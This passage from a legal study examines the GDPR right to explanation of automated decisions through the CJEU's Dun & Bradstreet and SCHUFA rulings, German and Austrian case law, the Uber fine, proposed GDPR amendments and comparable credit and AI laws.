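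The drafting history is good evidence that Article 22 contains no binding right to an explanation, since the legislators considered including one and moved it to the preamble. It is much weaker evidence about Article 15, because declining to add a right to one article does not narrow the meaning of another.

### Meaningful to whom?

Selbst and Powles based their reply on the word "meaningful". They argued that information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever one calls it, and that it has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who usually has no technical training. They proposed to test whether the information lets people do something, above all exercise their rights. Someone refused a loan, for example, should learn enough to tell whether they have a claim for discrimination. Beyond that minimum, they wanted the law to stay flexible about the form of an explanation,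 so that it would not rule out useful models that people can explain in some other way.

They also criticized the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Machine-learning models generally give the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the model, together with a person's data, also explains the decision about that person.

This is correct for complete accounts, but neither side thought the GDPR required a complete account. The distinction still matters for partial accounts. For example, the refused applicant in the Finnish case could not have worked out from a list of the credit score's factors which of them lost him the loan. Selbst and Powles doubted that a bare list would count as meaningful, so the two sides disagreed mostly about how detailed information must be to count as "meaningful".

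Selbst and Powles worried that the paper by Wachter and colleagues would do more harm through its title than through its argument. They predicted that the first company to face a lawsuit over these provisions would cite the paper. In the case that reached the CJEU, the company relied mainly on trade secrecy instead.

Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, read Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR together and derived a right to "legibility", meaning information that is both available and comprehensible. Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, agreed that the GDPR includes a right to explanation, but thought the dispute over it had drawn attention away from the regulation's wider rules on algorithmic accountability. Kaminski also argued that the articles must be read alongside the recitals and the data protection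 authorities' guidelines. Companies have a practical reason to read them this way, because those authorities enforce the law.

National courts began ruling on the question before scholars had agreed on an answer. In March 2021, in a case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the Amsterdam District Court required an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022). The court relied on Article 15, read in the light of Article 22.

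### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment indicated that she could not afford it. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

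The agency had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that what the agency had told her did not let her understand how it had arrived at its prediction about her. The court found that the agency had broken the law by not giving her the missing information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't.

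That judgment became final, but CK still got nothing. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency owed her and appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive at least:

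- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

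The court had reason to want the agency's account checked, because there were clear signs that it did not match what the agency had done. The information CK received showed a very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the EU Court of Justice. It asked what information has to contain to be "meaningful", and whether CK must be told which inputs the agency used, how they influenced her score and why she received it. It also asked whether the information had to be enough for her to check that it was true and mount a serious challenge. The remaining questions were what to do if verification would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether an Austrian rule protecting trade secrets was valid.

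### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU began by comparing how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It also read "logic" broadly, as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which software uses personal data to reach a result.

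The Court then considered the purpose of the right, with reasoning that resembles Selbst and Powles's. Article 22(3) gives people a right to state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. They can therefore ask for a decision-level explanation as well as a system-level one, which contradicts the main conclusion of Wachter and colleagues.

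Wachter and colleagues were still right that Recital 71 does not itself create a right. The Court used the recital to interpret Article 15, as its 1989 judgment allows. The Court did not discuss the drafting history.

The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the controller used. A company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its model is complicated.

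A company can't meet the duty by handing over the algorithm either. The Court ruled out a complex mathematical formula on its own and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A formula gives an ordinary customer nothing to object to, and a description of every step may hide the one that mattered. Cobbe and colleagues warn about this problem of excessive information. The Court's test is designed for people who want to know what went wrong, and the Vienna expert's list would have suited only those able to recalculate the score.

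The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed such explanations while arguing that the GDPR contained no binding right to one. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether this kind of explanation would be enough for CK.

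The words "actually applied" partly address the Vienna court's concern about false information. If the agency calculated one result for CK and a different one for the phone operator, it must explain the difference and how it reached the result that led to the refusal. Other parts of the GDPR also let CK demand the credit profile itself and check whether the data about her are correct.

### When the company claims a trade secret

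Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because a country can't decide in advance how every conflict between access and secrecy will end. The conflict has to be resolved case by case:

1. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court.
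2. The authority or court weighs the customer's interest in the information against the interests of the company or the other people. Wherever possible, it should choose a way of informing the customer that infringes nobody else's rights.
3. It can then order full or partial disclosure, as far as the customer needs this to have an effective legal remedy. Weighing the interests must not end with the customer learning nothing at all.

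An authority might, for example, let the company keep the exact weights in its formula secret but require it to tell the customer that her address counted most. The ruling protects secrecy less than Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in 2014, when it let the bureau withhold the weights because the law protected scoring formulas in general. Now a company has to show the weights to somebody, even if not to the customer.

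Customers still have no direct claim to the secret information. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic commentary on the judgment, therefore calls the ruling a first step. But the procedure suits the division of labour among forums, because an authority, unlike most customers, can employ people who understand a scoring formula.

### Two letters to the refused customer

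Suppose the credit agency now has to answer CK. The letters below and all the figures in them are invented, but the first letter includes two claims the agency really made, about equal weighting and her good credit standing.

> Dear Ms K., You asked how we assessed your creditworthiness. We use a recognised statistical method. Your score is P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the equally weighted sum of twelve socio-demographic characteristics. According to this calculation, your credit standing is very good. All other details are trade secrets, so we cannot share them.

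This letter fails in almost every respect. It gives a formula instead of an explanation and doesn't identify which of CK's data the agency used. The calculation it describes would have got her the contract, so it can't be the one behind the refusal. The agency also decided for itself that the rest was secret, when it should have submitted the disputed information to the authority or a court. Replacing the formula with thirty pages on the agency's statistical methods would not help.

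> Dear Ms K.,
>
> On 3 May your phone operator asked us how likely you were to pay your bills. Our software gave you 52 points out of 100, and the operator requires 60. We used your date of birth, your address, the date you moved there and our records of unpaid debts. We had no information about your income. Having no unpaid debts counted in your favour. You had lived at your address for only five months, and people in your postcode area pay late more often than average, which both counted against you. You would have had 63 points if you had lived there for two years, or 61 if your area had an average payment record. Either score would have been enough. A different age would have added at most 3 points, leaving you below 60. We told you earlier that your credit standing was very good. That calculation gave every item equal weight, while the one we used for the operator gives more weight to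 your address and how long you have lived there. We enclose your data and the score we sent to the operator. You can tell us if anything is wrong, contest the result, give us your view of it and ask a member of staff to review it. We consider the exact points for each postcode area a trade secret. We have sent them to the data protection authority, which will decide whether you may see them.

The second letter plausibly passes. From it, CK learns which data the agency used, what counted against her, which changes would have reversed the result and why the two assessments contradicted each other. If she had in fact lived at her address for three years, she would know what to correct and that the correction would probably affect the result.

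It would probably also satisfy Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025). Twelve days after the judgment, the authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers, warning that a blanket description of the scoring method was unlikely to be enough. Answers have to address the individual's own case, and companies that break the duty risk a fine.

The letter gives no reason why it is fair to judge people by their neighbours' payment records, and the CJEU's test does not require one. CK could still use the explanation to seek a justification.

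### Unanswered questions

CK has no obvious way to find out whether the second letter is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to check the explanation as well as her data, and pointed out that a company could otherwise give false information. The CJEU requires the explanation to describe what the company really did, but does not say how she can check it. The list of scores that the expert wanted contains other people's data, so it would go to the authority or court first. That gives them a chance to test the explanation, but the judgment doesn't require them to do so whenever a customer doubts it.

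It is also unclear how precise an explanation must be. In the second letter, the agency chose which three changes to mention, and a court might want more, or the weight of each factor. A company could choose changes that are accurate but unhelpful, or that draw attention away from a factor it would rather not discuss.

The Court refused to accept complexity as an excuse, but did not consider what happens if nobody can give a faithful explanation of a model's result. Selbst and Powles argued that if a technology can't provide what the law requires, nobody may lawfully use it for that purpose. The judgment can support that conclusion, though the Court did not draw it. The question may not arise very often, because the Court may accept a statement of how different data would have changed the result, which a company can often compute without understanding the model.

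In *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), the law firm CMS notes that the Court's procedure for trade secrets does not specify how much information a company must hand over, or how the authority must protect it. Practice may therefore differ between countries. CMS also expects some companies to stop claiming secrecy, and advises companies to write explanations full enough to make a dispute over their secrets unlikely. Customers could then get a better explanation without waiting for a regulator.

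The ruling covers only the fully automated decisions described in Article 22(1), although Article 15 requires information "at least" in those cases. CK's case qualified even though the phone operator turned her down. The Court had held in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. CMS thinks the CK ruling may influence how courts read Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which contains a separate right to explanation.

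After the CJEU's judgment, only the scope and content of the right to an explanation can be disputed, but some writers still treat its existence as an open question. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes scholars as divided between a limited right to be informed and a full right to explanation, and Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls the right "fundamental – yet controversial".

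The judgment did not decide CK's case, because the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then applies it to the dispute (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). CK had won her case against the agency in October 2019, but more than five years later the judges in Vienna still had to determine what the agency must tell her.

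## Which decisions escape that right, and who enforces it?

CK, the Austrian phone customer, had a right to an explanation because software alone had judged her creditworthiness and she was refused a contract as a result. If an employee had studied her file before turning her down, or if she had got the contract anyway, she would probably have had no claim. The right covers decisions described in Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU reads as setting three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based "solely" on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. Anyone whose case fails one condition can still ask for a copy of their data, but the company usually doesn't have to explain how it got from the data to the result.

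A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by stopping a benefit or ending a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The Austrian courts treated the loss of a phone contract costing €10 a month as serious enough when they found for CK.

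The conditions sort everyday cases roughly like this:

| Situation | Does the right apply? |
|---|---|
| An online lender's software rejects an application within seconds | Yes |
| Software discards half the applications for a job before a recruiter sees any | Probably, for the people it discarded |
| A recruiter reads every application alongside a software ranking, and often departs from the ranking | Probably not, because the recruiter decides |
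| A fraud score sends a benefit claim to an investigator, who clears it | Probably not, unless the delay itself did serious harm |
| A customer gets the loan but wants to know how the credit bureau calculated the score | No, according to the highest courts in Austria and Germany |
| A website uses a profile of a visitor to choose an advertisement | Usually not |

### Adding a human signature

An organisation can try to avoid the rule by having a person confirm what its software recommends. Suppose a lender's software recommends 400 refusals a day and the lender pays one employee to confirm them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the employee has 72 seconds for each file. The lender can then say that a human decided every case, and unless someone disproves this, none of the 400 applicants has a right to an explanation.

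Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in their joint guidelines of 2018, where they warned that a controller can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The employee with 72 seconds per file almost certainly fails this test.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case several drivers brought against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had blocked their accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had examined each case. A lower court had accepted this. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could demand information about the decisions.

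The outcome depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The drivers could not have known how long Uber's staff spent on a file or how often they overruled the software, but Uber could have produced records of both. If a court instead expects the applicant to prove that a reviewer did nothing useful, the claim will usually fail even if the reviewer only signed off on the software's decision.

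People also lose the right when a human reviews their case conscientiously. If a loan officer relies mostly on a score but also reads the applicant's payslips, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the GDPR gives the applicant no right to an explanation of how the score affected it. Article 22 was written to address machines deciding alone, but much of the software that affects people's lives only advises the person who decides.

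### When the score is the decision

Credit bureaus defended themselves even more simply, by saying that they decided nothing. Germany's largest bureau, SCHUFA, reports holding data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). SCHUFA sends a lender a score as a percentage, and the lender accepts or refuses the customer. When people asked for reasons, the bank blamed the score and SCHUFA said the bank had decided. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German case law, calls this a game of ping-pong and organised irresponsibility.

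A woman identified in court papers as OQ met this defence after a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about her score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the authority to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

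On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low, which would meet this test.

The CJEU treated the bureau's score as the decision mainly because applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation. The bureau would not owe one because it had made no decision, and the lender would be unable to give one because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The ruling places the duty on the organisation that has the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, so a bureau whose scores are decisive needs a legal exception to produce them.

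The judgment makes a nominal sign-off less useful for escaping the right. A bank employee may formally approve each refusal, but if the employee nearly always follows the score, the score can still count as the bureau's own automated decision. The sign-off then protects the bank but not the bureau. The judgment did not settle how an applicant could show that a bank had drawn strongly on a score when the bank held all the evidence.

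### Losing before anyone discusses the explanation

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study from the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, examines cases brought before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It groups the disputes by whether the right applies, what the explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. Academic debate has mostly been about content, but in ordinary credit cases people have often lost on whether the right applies, so those cases never reached the question of what the company should have told them.

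In an Austrian case, a man asked a credit bureau in April 2021 for the information it held on him. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his credit score. It ran these checks when customers wanted to pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad result could lead to an automatic refusal. The data protection authority found that the bureau owed him an explanation, and a court agreed. The bureau appealed again, objecting to having to answer for an automated decision that it might have encouraged "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

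Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), accepted the appeal in June 2026, more than five years after the man's request. The lower court had established that the score was generally a decisive factor in how the shop treated customers, but not that anyone had made a particular decision about this man, or how that decision affected him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the mere possibility of an effect is not enough.

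This is a reasonable reading of the GDPR, since nobody can explain a decision that never took place. But it is hard on customers. Someone who isn't offered payment by invoice at an online checkout may never learn that the shop looked up a score, let alone be able to prove it years later.

German courts have disagreed. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted a person's data, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. Less than three months later the appeal court in Munich, OLG München (2025), said it intended to reject a claim against automated scoring because a claimant must show that the score was decisive. It added that the GDPR calls for weighing interests case by case and does not support a general ban on scoring.

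Bayreuth seems to have been the exception. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), the law professor Ruth Janal complains that German civil courts mostly carried on with "business as usual" after the CJEU's rulings and found new arguments for their old position. She concludes that they were failing in their duty to make EU law effective. Janal also points to France, where private credit bureaus may not collect data on consumers at all. A person refused credit there at least has only the lender to question.

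### SCHUFA wins four appeals and loses most of the argument

Three weeks after that article appeared, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided four cases against SCHUFA. The cases arose from letters SCHUFA sent to people who asked for their data in 2023.

One man's letter listed every score that SCHUFA had given to companies about him in the previous twelve months, with a rating level, a probability that he would pay and a risk rating for each kind of data. His base score, a general figure that SCHUFA calculates for consumers, was 20.22 per cent. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, a lawyer's account of the case, reports that the probabilities SCHUFA had sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent. Despite all this detail, the letter did not explain why one enquiry made him look about ten times as reliable as another.

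A court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an explanation. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly reversed that ruling and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the data. SCHUFA appealed in his case and three similar ones.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court found for SCHUFA in all four cases, which the company celebrated in a press release. The court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported the same morning that the Dresden court must now rehear the cases.

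The written reasons were much less favourable to the company. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the four judgments, which use almost identical legal reasoning and deal with proof, secrecy, the base score and the wording of the claims.

The Federal Court named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If SCHUFA sends a company a customer's score and the company turns the customer down shortly afterwards, a court can now presume from the timing that the score was decisive. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Applicants no longer need a bank's internal documents, but they must still show that they were refused and when. The rule would therefore not help someone in the Austrian man's position unless he could show that the shop had turned him down.

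SCHUFA had argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. The Federal Court rejected this as a general defence. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. The types include past defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use, the length of the credit history, and general data such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses. In 2014, the same court had let SCHUFA keep its weights secret. The change follows from the case-by-case balancing that the CJEU required in CK's case. SCHUFA can still try to show that a particular detail deserves protection.

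The Federal Court doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score. Rijo describes it as a figure that SCHUFA computes only for consumers, and a lender cannot draw strongly on a score it never sees. The Bayreuth court, however, had said that SCHUFA starts from the base score and adjusts it for the enquiring company's industry and the type of deal. If that is right, SCHUFA could hardly explain the score a bank received without explaining the base score too. The outcome of this factual dispute matters to consumers because SCHUFA reports the base score to them directly.

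The Federal Court found two parts of the claimants' requests too imprecise, so the claimants must rewrite them. People who don't know how a scoring system works will often struggle to say exactly what they want to know about it. Later claimants should find this easier, because their lawyers can copy the wording that eventually succeeds.

The four claimants now face further proceedings in Dresden, three years after SCHUFA's letters. The presumption about proof is probably the most valuable part for everyone else, because it removes the obstacle on which so many claims had failed.

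Hubrig still considers the judgments a defeat for democratic control. The Dresden court had come close to requiring SCHUFA to disclose its weights to anyone who asked. Under the Federal Court's approach, people can find out how the system works only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it, so a right meant to give them control over their data becomes a way to limit damage afterwards. This criticism describes the effect accurately, but the Federal Court did not invent the restriction. Article 15 refers to the decisions in Article 22, and Austria's highest administrative court reads it the same way. The words "at least" in Article 15 might have supported a more generous reading. Even so, explanations of individual scores would tell people little about how scoring treats the population as a whole. For that, they need the kind of system-level account that Lazar thinks is owed to the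 political community, and a regulator or a publication duty is a more promising way to get it.

The lawsuits also concern a scoring method that SCHUFA is replacing. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been introducing a new score based on twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. By June, the consumer federation was reporting complaints that the new score was hard to understand.

Germany's legislators wrote their own rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. They wanted to give bureaus and lenders legal certainty after the CJEU's 2023 judgment. Bitkom (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, argued in February that the draft would not achieve this, and objected in particular to its absolute ban on using address data. Such a ban would have stopped the lender from counting where the Finnish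 applicant lived, which an explanation would only have disclosed to him.

### What a regulator can do that an applicant can't

A data protection authority can investigate without waiting for a customer to prove that a score caused a refusal. It can demand a company's records, order the company to change its practice, and impose a fine. For breaches of people's rights under the GDPR, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

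The Dutch authority used these powers to fine Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customers' reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it blocked the account permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn through Uber. The authority found that these were fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and that Uber had given drivers less information about them than Article 13 requires.

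The case started when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. That authority passed the matter to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the practices. The company has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

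The authority looked at how Uber treated drivers in general and asked whether software should have been making these decisions at all, which is a more basic question than whether Uber had explained them well. No driver therefore had to win an argument about the meaning of "meaningful information". Acting together also helped the drivers, because 171 complaints suggest a pattern in a way that one account blocked by mistake does not. But drivers whose accounts Uber blocked in 2018 waited about eight years for the fine, which goes to the state and does not replace the income they lost.

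Regulators can also be an obstacle to enforcement. The Hessian authority had turned OQ away, and her case reached the CJEU only because she sued the authority. PwC's *EuGH*, an accounting firm's summary of the CJEU's rulings on credit bureaus that day, also covers two related cases about how long SCHUFA may store information on people's discharge from debt. Those rulings require that national courts be able to review an authority's binding decisions in full, on the substance as well as the procedure. An authority therefore can't end the matter by showing that it received and considered a complaint.

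The Wiesbaden court has since used this power of review. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, it found that SCHUFA had broken the law by failing to explain which factors had produced a consumer's score of 85.96 per cent and how they were weighted. The consumer's loan application then failed. Most people would probably think 85.96 per cent was a good score, so the number alone did little to explain the result. The court told the data protection authority to make SCHUFA provide a proper explanation.

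People in Germany have two routes to the same explanation. They can sue SCHUFA in the civil courts, where the presumption about proof now helps them. Or they can complain to the authority and, if it does nothing, sue it in the administrative courts. The advantage of the second route is that the authority can require SCHUFA to change how it answers everyone. Both routes have so far taken years, and few people will wait that long to learn why they didn't get a loan.

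### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon change the rules these courts have been interpreting. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its changes to Article 22 and to access requests are directly relevant to explanations of automated decisions.

Article 22 is currently worded as a right with exceptions. The Commission proposes to reword it as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The grounds would stay the same, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, data protection authorities strictly interpret the requirement that an automated decision be "necessary" for the contract. A bank that could employ loan officers will find it difficult to show that its automated refusals meet this requirement.

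The new wording could help or hinder people's access to explanations. Under Article 22(3), people could still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Companies would also have less reason to employ someone just to approve the software's decisions, so more of them might admit that their decisions are automated, which would give more customers a right to an explanation. But people and regulators would lose some of their ability to argue that software should not have made the decision at all. That was the main charge against Uber, and under the new wording a company in its position could try to argue that its contracts with drivers made automated blocking necessary.

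The change to access requests is more clearly a risk. Companies may already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for them. The Commission would extend this to requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Its examples include someone who makes a request hoping the company will refuse it, so that they can demand compensation.

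Answering such requests costs companies money, but people who ask about a score usually care less about data protection than about getting credit or building a case against whoever refused it. Today their motive doesn't matter. In October 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could demand a first free copy of his medical records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. Under the amendment, a company would still have to show abuse, and wanting to contest a decision ought not to count, since the CJEU has said that the explanation is meant to let people contest decisions. But even a weak accusation of abuse could add another dispute to cases that already take years.

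The Commission says it does not intend to weaken people's protection, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) repeats this. The June document is a draft of the position that the member states' governments would take into negotiations, and it contains amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The governments also discussed trade secrets, but mainly in connection with the Data Act, a separate law on access to data, such as data from connected devices. The draft would let companies withhold trade secrets under that law if the secrets were at high risk of reaching organisations in countries that protect them poorly, but a credit bureau could not use this provision to avoid explaining a score.

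The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), the same day as the Federal Court's judgments in Germany. The position is a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament, and the GDPR will change only if both adopt the same text. In March, the heads of government had called for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of the year.

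## What do other laws require?

The GDPR does little for a loan applicant if a loan officer really read her file before refusing her, because software alone did not make the decision. Other laws require explanations in different circumstances. American credit law requires one when a lender refuses credit, whether or not a computer was involved. The EU's new consumer credit rules require one when the credit check involves any automated processing, and the EU's AI Act requires one for certain sensitive uses of AI.

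Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of 5,000 (in euros, dollars or whatever the local currency is) to buy a used car. The bank's own statistical model gives her 571 points, and the pass mark is 600. A loan officer compares the score with her payslips and bank statements. The officer could approve the loan anyway, but turns her down. What the bank then has to tell her depends on where she lives:

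| Law | What triggers the duty | What the bank must tell her | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A decision based solely on automated processing | Nothing about how it decided, if the officer's review was genuine | Complain to the data protection authority or sue |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Any automated processing of personal data in the credit check | How it assessed her, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Give her view and have the bank review the decision |
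| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, but in effect not before December 2027 | Complain to a market surveillance authority |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit | The principal reasons, usually no more than four | Sue for damages |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Software that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker | Nothing, because the officer decided | Complain to the state's privacy agency |
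| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Nothing about how it decided, if the officer's review was genuine | Complain to the regulator or sue |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on someone's rights | An explanation, if the bank's process counts as automated | Sue if the bank refuses |
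| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department's use of software to make or support a decision | Nothing, because a bank is not a federal department | Rely on other laws |

### Consumer credit in the EU

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills much of the gap that the GDPR leaves. The national laws that implement it apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers every credit check that involves automated processing of personal data, so it applies even though an officer made the final decision. The woman can ask for a clear explanation, state her view and have the bank review its assessment and its refusal.

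The lender must give this explanation even if a credit bureau calculated the score, so it will have to either get the details it needs from the bureau by contract or buy scores it can explain.

A lender covered by the directive could not lawfully tell an applicant, as Svea Ekonomi first did, that it did not need to justify its decision. It would also struggle to defend a credit check that ignored income, because the directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income and expenses.

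The directive doesn't cover people borrowing for a business, and mortgages have their own directive. Because it is addressed to governments, a consumer generally can't enforce it directly against a private bank if their country is late in passing the necessary law. Courts have also not had time to decide how detailed a "clear" explanation must be. They may well follow the CJEU's answer in CK's case, since both laws are meant to let people contest the result.

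### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is mostly product safety law. It sets out how companies must test, document and supervise AI systems. Article 86 is unusual because it gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call this the Act's only individual right in the strict sense in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The European Parliament added the right in June 2023, after the Commission's draft and the Council's position had both left it out.

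Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's online edition of the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

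The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing claims for public benefits, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, and setting prices for health and life insurance. The entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud. The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, so it probably doesn't cover a program that only applies rules written by people, and probably wouldn't have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme.

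How much the software has to contribute to a decision is less clear. Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, while a recital narrows this to decisions based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the legislators deliberately made the article wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU then widened Article 22 in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, which removed much of the need for a separate right. But Wendehorst and Dorffner assume that the legislators meant Article 86 to add something. They conclude in *Enlightenment 4.0*, following Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), that it covers any use of a system that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the result.

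That reading would cover the woman's loan. The recital's wording might not cover it if the officer gave the payslips more weight than the score. A recital can't override an article, but a court can use it to choose between two readings of the article. A bank that doesn't want to explain its decision will choose the narrower reading.

A bank might also avoid having to explain a decision by relying on Article 6(3) of the Act, which removes a system from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 doesn't apply if the system's maker properly relied on that exception when designing the product, but they would not let the bank invoke the exception by arguing that it had used a high-risk system only in a minor way. Otherwise each deployer could decide for itself whether it owed anyone an explanation, and the applicant would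 have no way to check.

### What "main elements" means

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR also applies to Article 86 of the AI Act. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and the Court worked out what the GDPR requires by asking what people need to exercise their other rights. BEUC quotes Kaminski, who makes the same point that someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination has to see which factors the decision-maker used.

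On this basis, BEUC wants explanations that help people notice breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data, poor testing or a lack of human oversight. That is a broad reading of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that bought its model may not know how the supplier tested it, and an applicant is poorly placed to judge the answer. The narrower part of BEUC's argument is more convincing. It is hard to call an explanation meaningful if the woman can't tell from it whether she has grounds to object, and the recital to Article 86 describes the explanation as a basis for exercising rights.

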